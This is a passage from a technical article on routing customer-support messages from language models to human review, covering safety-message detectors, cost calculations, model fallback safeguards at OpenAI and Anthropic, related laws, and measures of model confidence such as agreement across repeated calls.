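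The $4 figure is also incomplete because it covers the reviewer's time but not the harm to a customer when a stranger reads about her suicidal thoughts or wrongly calls the police. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company sent conversations about planned violence against others to human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Reading a message and acting on it outside the conversation can cause different harms, so each step needs its own threshold.

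The rule also assumes that the reviewer handles safety messages better than the software does. Under the formula for cascades, with an error costing $20,000, escalation saves money when the software's chance of mishandling a message exceeds the reviewer's by more than 0.0002. If the software mishandles 2% of safety messages and the reviewer 1%, each review costs $4 and saves $200 on average. If the rates are reversed, each review loses $204 on average. The reviewer has to be better than the software but doesn't have to meet the 0.9998 standard. The desk can find out whether the reviewer is better only by checking the work of both.

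Experts disagree about how to handle safety matters well, so the people who review escalated cases are unlikely to be almost perfectly reliable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because they were judging replies rather than deciding what to do about a person.

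A Canadian case shows how an escalation can go wrong after the detector has worked. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human review. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged in February 2026 that the account's owner, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life.

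The company has since loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account to the police. We can't tell from this case how often reviewers make such mistakes, since the public hears about few of the accounts they clear. Looser criteria will also bring the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

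### Errors in the category detector

The rule can apply only after a category detector has recognised a safety message. The detector may be a list of keywords, a small classifier or another question to the language model. If it misses the burned hand, the software treats the message like any other refund request. The rule therefore replaces the risk of a wrong confidence label with the risk of a missed detection.

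Suppose 10 of the desk's 1,000 daily messages are safety matters and the software mishandles 20% of those the detector misses. Each miss then costs an expected $4,000. A narrow detector catches 95% of safety messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others, while a broad one catches 99% and wrongly flags 10%.

| Per day | Narrow detector | Broad detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety messages caught, of 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
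| Ordinary messages flagged, of 990 | 19.8 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are safety messages | 32% | 9% |
| Cost of reviews | $117 | $436 |
| Expected harm from missed messages | $2,000 | $400 |
| Total | $2,117 | $836 |

The broad detector costs about $317 more a day in false alarms, plus $2 for the extra safety messages it catches, and prevents $1,600 of expected harm. It looks worse by the usual standard for an alarm, since ten out of eleven of its flags are false. (Some flagged messages would have gone to review anyway because of low confidence, so the real difference in review costs is smaller.)

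The cost estimate matters more here than it did for the rule itself. The broad detector is cheaper only if a mishandled message costs more than about $4,000. At the original estimate of $20,000, it is cheaper only if at least about 2 in 1,000 messages are safety messages.

Real cases may be even rarer in large consumer services. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the broad detector would raise about 200 flags for every real case. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

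Flagging a message costs $4 and missing a safety message costs $4,000, so the desk should set its detector to flag any message with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a safety matter. If the detector is a language model that states this chance as a number, the desk again depends on a stated confidence, this time near 0 instead of near 1. Asking the model a broad yes-or-no question ("Could this message involve an injury, however minor?") avoids the number, but the desk still has to measure how many safety messages this misses.

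#### Measuring what the detector misses

Missed safety messages are harder to count than false alarms because reviewers see only the messages the detector flags, and the rest are handled automatically. With the narrow detector, only about one unflagged message in 1,900 is a safety matter, so a check of 1,000 unflagged messages would more likely than not find none. By the rule of three, showing that a detector catches at least 99% of safety messages requires testing it on 300 known ones without a miss. Finding 300 in ordinary traffic means reading about 30,000 messages.

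Invented test messages are easier to obtain, but the rule of three assumes independent cases, and a detector may miss the same kind of message every time. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's service for health questions, which is meant to show a banner linking to a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. One invented patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that included no objective medical findings and in none of the 16 that included normal findings, although the risk was the same.

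The researchers then ran 14 vignettes on suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for 4 of the vignettes and never appeared in the 160 responses to the other 10. Among vignettes where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, only one in six triggered it. A desk that happened to test 16 versions of a vignette that worked would have counted 16 successes but tested only one kind of message.

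The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that AI tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, and between 8% and 29% as more urgent. Judging symptoms is harder than noticing that a customer mentions a burn, and the studies defined their errors differently. Still, these ranges suggest that the broad detector's 99% would be hard to reach and that the narrow detector's 2% false-alarm rate is optimistic.

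### Mixed and unforeseen categories

The detector should be a separate check on every message rather than an "injury" option in the list of labels, because customers may mention an injury while asking about something else. "Where is my parcel? By the way, the last kettle gave me a shock" is mainly a delivery question, and a model that has to choose one label will probably choose "delivery". The test messages should also include long complaints that mention the injury in a single line, since surrounding details made such a difference in the ChatGPT Health study.

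A list of categories also leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. It gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says he can drive around the clock. He expresses no wish to hurt himself, so a self-harm detector has nothing to flag. By October the company had added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on AI to the areas it was working on. On the support desk, a similar gap might be a report that a toy's battery cover comes loose, made before any child has swallowed the battery.

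Sometimes a safety warning is spread across several messages. A customer might ask on Monday whether a new heater should smell, ask on Tuesday whether a plug can turn brown, and request a refund on Wednesday. OpenAI has tried to address such patterns in ChatGPT by giving the model summaries of earlier safety-related context. In its own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, performance on safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI still calls the problem difficult and long-term. A support desk could more simply run the detector on the customer's last few messages together.

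Under a catch-all rule, the software sends any message that fits none of the labels to a person, and reviewers record why. When the same reason keeps coming up, the desk adds it to the detector. The rule won't catch a dangerous message that looks like an ordinary refund request, so the desk still needs to read a random sample of the messages handled automatically.

### Delay and overloaded reviewers

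Escalating a safety message can do harm if it delays the reply. A customer who smells gas at 11 p.m. needs to be told immediately to leave the house, so holding her message for a reviewer who starts at 9 a.m. is worse than sending a standard automatic reply.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name someone the company may notify about a serious risk of self-harm. When the automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT immediately tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, which contains no chat details. The company aims to finish the review within an hour. A desk could likewise send safety advice and an emergency number immediately and leave decisions about compensation to a person.

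A Chinese draft regulation required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly brought up self-harm. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the scholar Jeremy Daum objects that the sudden appearance of another person in a conversation the user thought was private could add to their distress.

Too many flags overload reviewers. If $4 pays for six minutes of a reviewer's time, the narrow detector creates about three hours of work a day and the broad one about eleven, which is more than one person can do in a day. The backlog delays the real cases, and a reviewer who has just closed ten false alarms may read the next message carelessly. The broad detector saves the desk about $1,280 a day, but that saving disappears if the extra volume makes reviewers mishandle one more safety message in every 150.

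Sorting the flags reduces this problem. The desk could put messages that mention a current danger first, or have a stronger model remove obvious false alarms, such as "this price is killing me". The stronger model also makes mistakes, so the desk should count its misses together with the detector's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a staged process for possible violence. Automated systems flag an account, then trained staff read the surrounding conversation and dismiss low-risk cases. Only cases with signs of serious harm get an in-depth investigation against structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

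### A stronger model, a weaker model or a person

OpenAI and Anthropic both route flagged messages from one model to another, but in different categories and for opposite reasons. A message from a user in distress should go to the model most likely to handle it well, because a bad answer could do harm. If a request could help someone make a weapon, a good answer is the danger, so the request should go to a model that knows less. Confidence doesn't help with routing weapons requests, because a model that is both confident and correct is more dangerous in those cases.

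| Flagged content | Original model | New destination |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of acute distress | Any model the user chose in ChatGPT | A reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| High-risk cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
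| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 | None (blocked) |

#### Distress and the stronger model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced the first of these routes. In the company's tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, applied safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of distressed users' conversations with and without routing. By October 2025 it estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common, but it attributes this mainly to an updated model, so we can't tell from the figure how much routing contributed.

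Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that users who didn't ask might never notice, and that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch. Many users objected. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one paying user who complained of "silent overrides" and a model picker that was "basically UI theater". Another user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that the replacement was more limited and disrupted ongoing projects.

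OpenAI's Reddit question session about GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments, many of them about the router. The Decoder reported that users criticized the router for reacting to complaints about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. Some wanted paying customers to be able to turn it off. The Decoder also notes that this forum's users are unusually engaged and that most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of model, so the thread can't be used to estimate how common such false alarms are. Still, the complaints show that false alarms can frustrate users even when no reviewer has to read the message.

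#### Dangerous knowledge and the weaker model

Small AI systems check each request to Claude Fable 5 and the model's output, and when one detects protected content, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made these detectors too broad at first. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when the model came out in June 2026, it fell back to Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. This let the company release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier.

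Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed its biology classifier in August. It rewrote the rules defining allowed and protected content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 now usually handles questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

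Such a reduction is an improvement only if the detector doesn't miss too many more safety messages as a result. If retraining cut the desk's false alarms from 99 a day to 15 and the broad detector still caught 99% of safety messages, the daily cost would fall from $836 to about $500. If it caught only 95%, the cost would rise to about $2,100. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say what share of harmful requests the classifier lets through.

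Anthropic tells users more about the switch than OpenAI did about its distress router. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users see a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the reply. They can turn off automatic switching, but the safeguard remains, because the conversation then pauses until they edit the message or choose a less capable model. Organisations with legitimate work in biology or cyber defence can apply for verified access. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

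OpenAI has a comparable rule for cybersecurity. Its *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, with the answering model visible in the request logs. The more recent *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may temporarily limit a customer's access to these models while it reviews suspicious activity.

These rules also affect desks that have nothing to do with biology or hacking. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Developers have to switch on the fallback in every request, and Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often omit it. If the fallback is off, the desk gets no label and should send the message to a person. When the fallback is on, a different model may have written the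 confidence number, and a threshold chosen for Fable 5 may not suit Opus 4.8, so the software should record which model answered each message.

The message about the burned hand should go to a person with the authority to act. A stronger model might write a kinder and more careful reply, but it can't examine the heater, and the desk probably wouldn't let it decide on compensation or a recall. A weaker model would be no safer, because the customer isn't asking for dangerous knowledge.

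### Legal duties to escalate

Some laws already require particular responses to self-harm, though the two clearest examples exclude customer service. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, enacted in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal content, and the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they made such referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

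California's law requires a referral but no human review. An automatic notice costs almost nothing to send, which favours a broad detector. The main drawback of false alarms is that users may learn to ignore the notice.

China's rules go further. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the version that took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider that detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). The rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction and expressly exclude "intelligent customer service".

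Neither law requires a provider to report threats against other people to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues for such a duty where the threat is clear. It concedes that this duty might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, and proposes that an independent body of experts decide difficult cases.

A support desk that only handles orders therefore seems to fall outside both the Californian and the Chinese rules, but a shop that gives its assistant a personality and encourages customers to return to chat would need to check whether they apply. Product-safety law may separately require a seller to report an injury, whether a person or a program reads the complaint.

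### Milder rules for ordinary categories

Most categories don't need a rule as strict as the one for injuries. Where an error costs $40, the desk can check a sample of messages in each category and compare the expected cost of errors per message with the $4 cost of a review. If the model is right on 97% of delivery questions, errors cost an average of $1.20 per question, so the desk should automate the whole category. If it is right on 60% of warranty disputes, the average is $16, so a person should read every one.

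The evidence for such a rule is much easier to collect. At a threshold of 0.9, the rule of three requires only about 30 messages without an error, compared with 15,000 for safety messages. But a category with 97% accuracy would pass that test only 40% of the time, so it is better to check more messages and allow some errors. Six errors in 200, for example, would put the true error rate between about 1% and 6%, below the 10% that the threshold allows.

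A category's measured accuracy can be misleading when the sample is small. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted 150 invented messages from kidney patients by urgency, 50 at each level. It got 140 right in each of two runs, but its accuracy on emergencies rose from 92% to 98% while its accuracy on non-urgent messages fell from 98% to 92%. In the first run it got 46 of the 50 emergencies right, so its true accuracy on them could be from about 81% to 97%. A desk that requires 90% accuracy couldn't tell from that run whether to automate the category.

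The desk should group the checked messages by the label the model gave, because the software has only that label to route by. Suppose the model labels a quarter of the warranty disputes "delivery". The software will not apply the warranty rule to those messages. It will handle them automatically as "delivery" messages, and they will lower that group's accuracy.

The desk can also choose something between full automation and full review. The software could answer a question on its own but wait for a person to approve any payment, or hold a cancellation for an hour so that the customer can object. Categories near the threshold are harder to route. If the model labels 90% of refund requests correctly, automating them all costs the same as reviewing them all, and the desk can save money only with a signal that separates correct labels from wrong ones within the category.

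## Agreement across repeated calls as a measure of confidence

Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.95 on almost every refund message. We can't tell from that which labels are wrong, but repeating the call might help. The agreement score is the share of calls that return the most common label. A message labeled "refund" in all five of five calls scores 1.0, while one labeled "refund" three times and "cancellation" twice scores 0.6.

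The score grew out of self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed for reasoning problems. The model works through the same problem several times, and the most common final answer is selected. The method is based on the assumption that an answer the model keeps reaching is more likely to be right. Researchers later used the share of attempts that produced the most common answer as a measure of confidence.

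### Collecting and counting the answers

Repeated calls are informative only if they can give different answers. The simplest way to allow this is to send the same prompt several times with some randomness in the sampling, which shows how concentrated the model's answers are. The desk can also reword the prompt or reorder the labels to see whether the answer depends on wording or order. Or it can use a different model, which may have learned different mistakes.

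Next, the software has to decide which answers count as the same. For labels, it can usually ignore capitals and punctuation and map variants such as "refund request" to "refund". Otherwise it will count equivalent answers as disagreements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with trivia questions, where the matching rule treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Checking the apparent errors by hand and dropping one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. The study used the same rule to compare repeated answers, so it may have missed some agreement too.

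The software then counts the replies. It should include refusals and unreadable replies in the total, because otherwise one answer of "refund" and two refusals would look like perfect agreement.

### Free text and semantic entropy

Matching is harder when the model answers in its own words. Suppose the desk asks what a customer wants and gets these five replies:

- a refund for the kettle
- their money back for the kettle
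- to be refunded for the kettle
- a replacement kettle
- a new kettle instead of this one

No two of the five replies are identical, so a literal comparison gives an agreement score of 0.2. Grouping them by meaning produces one group of three and one of two, which raises the score to 0.6.

Under a common test, called mutual entailment, two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model can judge this. "A refund for the kettle and the postage" implies "a refund for the kettle", but the second doesn't imply the first, so the two answers belong in different groups.

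Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. If p(g) is the share of answers in group g, a simple version based on counts is

H = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g),

where the sum runs over all groups. In the example, H = −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67. A higher value means more uncertainty.

| Sizes of the groups | Agreement score | Semantic entropy |
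|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Unlike the agreement score, entropy distinguishes a model whose answers split between two options from one whose minority answers are spread across several. With three calls, the two measures rank messages identically, so a desk that uses three calls and fixed labels gains nothing from entropy.

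### Getting different answers when temperature is gone

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has computed. At lower temperatures, it picks the most likely tokens more often, and at 0 the answers hardly vary.

Temperature has a large effect on agreement. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 and "cancellation" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises "refund" to 0.988. Three calls then all agree 96% of the time, compared with 73% at a temperature of 1. A desk that changes the temperature has to choose its agreement threshold again.

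Many current models no longer offer the choice.

| Model | Can the user set temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No |

OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature parameter unless reasoning effort is "none". For the Claude models, the evidence comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Sonnet 5 ignores the parameter, and OpenRouter says the same about Opus 4.7. But Meyer and colleagues found that the interface they used for Sonnet 5 rejected the parameter. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests to Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature, which implies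 that this older model still accepts them.

The developer Schmalbach reports that the two Gemini Flash models ignore the setting and that later generations will return an error. Google Cloud strongly recommends the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance.

If a model ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, an engineer who sets it to 0 to get a stable label may still get a random one and not know it.

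Repeated calls are still possible without control of the setting, because models may vary their answers at the default. Meyer and colleagues used Sonnet 5 this way. A desk can run the same 100 messages several times to see how often the labels change. If they almost never change, it can reword the prompt, shuffle the list of labels or send some of the calls to another model. These changes add variation, so a score from reworded prompts isn't comparable with one from identical calls.

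### What a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose the desk has four labels and makes three calls for each message. Each call is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three labels. All three calls are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Each call gives a particular wrong label with probability 0.2/3, and there are three wrong labels, so all three calls agree on a wrong label with probability 3 × (0.2/3)³ ≈ 0.0009. A unanimous label is therefore right in 0.512/0.5129 ≈ 99.8% of cases.

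The calculation assumes that the three calls make errors independently, which is doubtful when one model reads the same message three times. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong label on 15% of messages. To keep overall accuracy at 80%, each call must be right on 0.80/0.85 = 94.1% of the rest. If the errors on those remaining messages are independent, all three calls are right on 0.85 × 0.941³ = 70.9% of all messages and agree on a wrong label on just over 15%. A unanimous label is then right only 82.5% of the time.

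| Per 1,000 messages | Independent errors | Same wrong label repeated on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All three calls agree | 513 | 859 |
| Unanimous labels that are right | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| Two of three calls agree | 421 | 136 |
| Two-to-one majority labels that are right | 91.1% | 97.9% |

At 82.5%, the desk shouldn't act on unanimous labels, because the expected cost of an error is $7 and a review costs $4. Under these assumptions, acting on them saves money only if the model repeats the same wrong label on fewer than about 6.5% of messages, or roughly a third of all its errors.

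When the model repeats the same errors across calls, a split vote in the example is more likely to be correct than a unanimous one. This is partly because the example makes all the other messages equally easy. On a real desk, the split votes would include the hardest messages, so unanimous votes might still be more accurate. But the desk can't assume that more agreement means more accuracy until it has checked.

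The table also shows that an agreement score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. With independent errors, answers with a score of 0.67 are correct 91% of the time, so a desk that read the score as a 67% chance of being correct would send those messages to review unnecessarily.

Three calls also give a coarse score, with only three possible values. An answer that the model gives 70% of the time will appear in all three calls in 0.7³ = 34% of trials. An answer it gives 95% of the time will be missing from at least one call in 14% of trials. Adding calls makes the score more precise, but slowly. For the 70% answer, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3/n), which is 0.26 for three calls, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for twenty. Agreement cannot reveal an error that the model makes on every call, however many calls are used.

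### Agreement against stated confidence

In the most recent direct comparison, stated confidence was much better than agreement across repeated calls at separating right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered and stated its confidence in one call, then rated how likely the answer was to be true in a separate call. Each model also answered the question in three more calls, and agreement was the share of these answers that matched the original.

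| | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Confidence stated in a separate call | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three further calls | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of agreement and confidence stated with the answer | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

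All three further calls repeated the original answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The repeated mistakes included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

Stated confidence must have been lower on most of DeepSeek's four unanimous errors than on its right answers. If it had not distinguished those four from right answers at all, AUROC could not have exceeded 7/9, or 0.78, even with perfect ranking of the other five errors, but it was 0.956. Stated confidence therefore contained information here that agreement across three calls didn't. This may be partly because three calls are too few, since an answer the model gives only 70% of the time would often appear in all three.

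Each model made eight or nine errors, so one or two different answers could change these figures a lot. Averaging the two signals slightly improved DeepSeek's ranking and worsened Sonnet's, but neither change was statistically reliable. Stated confidence was also less stable than one would expect from its AUROC. When the researchers kept the answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words with the same meaning, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers.

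For smaller and older models, agreement across repeated calls has often been a better measure of confidence than a single stated number, as in the medical image study and the tests of GPT-3.5 with five plain calls. Repeating calls therefore seems to help most when the stated number is uninformative, though the studies also differ in their tasks and numbers of calls.

The comparison goes back to evaluations such as that of Xiong and colleagues in 2023. Meyer and colleagues note that this early work found no method of eliciting confidence that was best everywhere, and no method is best everywhere in the newer results either.

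### Errors the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the mistakes that repeated calls can't expose. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They counted all other mistakes as inconsistent errors. Sampling at a low temperature makes repetition more likely, so some of the self-consistent errors might have been inconsistent at a higher one.

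Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

The remaining errors therefore become harder to catch as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors in 1,000 messages and a larger one makes 80, with 50 self-consistent errors in each case. Agreement would miss 25% of the small model's errors and 63% of the larger model's. Results from the two models Meyer and colleagues tested loosely fit this concern. Six of the models' 17 errors were unanimous, although the check for repetition was much weaker than requiring 16 matching answers.

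Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods distinguished right answers from each kind of error. The averages below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

| Average AUROC | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
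| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method for inconsistent errors and the worst for self-consistent ones, where its values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The poor result follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the researchers selected errors on which the answers didn't vary. Right answers sometimes do vary, so these errors could look more certain than right answers.

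The drop in the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Token probabilities did little better than chance. Asking the model to judge its own answer still helped somewhat, which gives a desk a reason to keep the confidence field when it adds repeated calls. Tan and colleagues didn't test a stated percentage, though, so applying this result to a confidence field is a guess. The classifier did best, but it learned from labelled answers, and its average fell to 0.75 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial suppliers generally don't offer.

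### Whether other prompts and models make different mistakes

When one model repeatedly makes the same mistake, a different model might not make it. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

If that figure held for the desk, a second model would help a great deal. In the example with repeated errors, 859 messages had a unanimous label, which was right for 709 and wrong for 150. Suppose a second model confirms 80% of the right labels and 9.6% of the wrong ones. The two models then agree on 581 messages, and 97.5% of those labels are right, well above the desk's threshold of 0.90. However, 142 right labels go to review because the second model disagrees with them.

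The models' wrong answers will probably overlap more on the desk. A message with four possible labels has only three wrong ones, compared with countless wrong answers to a trivia question, so two models that are both wrong will often match by chance. The 9.6% also counts only cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer every time, and a single call would match somewhat more often. The figure comes from one pair of models, one five times the size of the other. The desk can tolerate some additional overlap, since labels that both models agree on would stay above 90% accuracy until the second model confirmed about 42% of the first model's wrong labels.

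Whether changing the model helps also depends on the cause of the error. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated mistakes may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training. Models trained on the same false claim could share a mistake, and so could models given the same flawed prompt by the desk. If the prompt defines "cancellation" so loosely that it covers returns, changing the model won't help, but rewriting the definition might.

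There is little evidence that rewording the prompt helps on its own. It should help when a mistake depends on the order of the labels or an ambiguous phrase, but not when the model has learned something false. SteerConf did better than five plain calls, but it also used a different formula to combine the results, so the comparison doesn't show that rewording kept the model from repeating the same errors.

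A second model can also help by reading the original answer instead of writing its own. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processed the answer, and combined it with the classifier for the first model. Average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions, the second model's size mattered more than its family. AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 0.845 and 0.836 with 3-billion-parameter models from the same two families.

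### When training teaches a model its own consistency

A desk with many checked answers might train a model to predict its own accuracy instead of calling it repeatedly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what ten small open models learn from such training. Before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, the models had to predict their accuracy, defined as the probability they gave to the right option.

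Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on new topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers measured confidence, which they read from generated text before training and from an added component afterward.

They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency. For a question with M options, they defined consistency as

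1 − H/ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to the options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks them equally often. A model that always picks the same wrong option has perfect consistency and zero accuracy.

On medical topics outside its training set, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never fell below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

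The difference seems to depend on how close the new questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems were similar to the ones in training, so a model could learn how well it does on problems of that kind. When the arithmetic-trained models answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. The same shift appeared across 38,581 individual test questions as the distance from the training data grew.

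Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Its own consistency is available on any question, so this signal carries over to unfamiliar topics. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that human confidence in perceptual judgements also reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

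Training a model on a desk's own checked messages could therefore teach it where it tends to fail on familiar requests. When a new product brings unfamiliar complaints, the trained confidence may only approximate the agreement score with less computation, and share its blind spot. The experiments covered only small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so larger reasoning models may learn something different.

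#### Putting many answers into one number

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state a confidence based on how often it answered a question correctly across repeated calls. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and set the target confidence for each question by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

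Unlike agreement scores, these targets require an answer key. Ten identical wrong answers have an agreement score of 1.0, but Cacioli's target for them is 5%. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. This is unsurprising because the signal is a count of right answers, and it doesn't show how well agreement would do without the key. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly define calibration as a match between the stated number and accuracy over repeated samples, and note that the model can't compute that accuracy itself.

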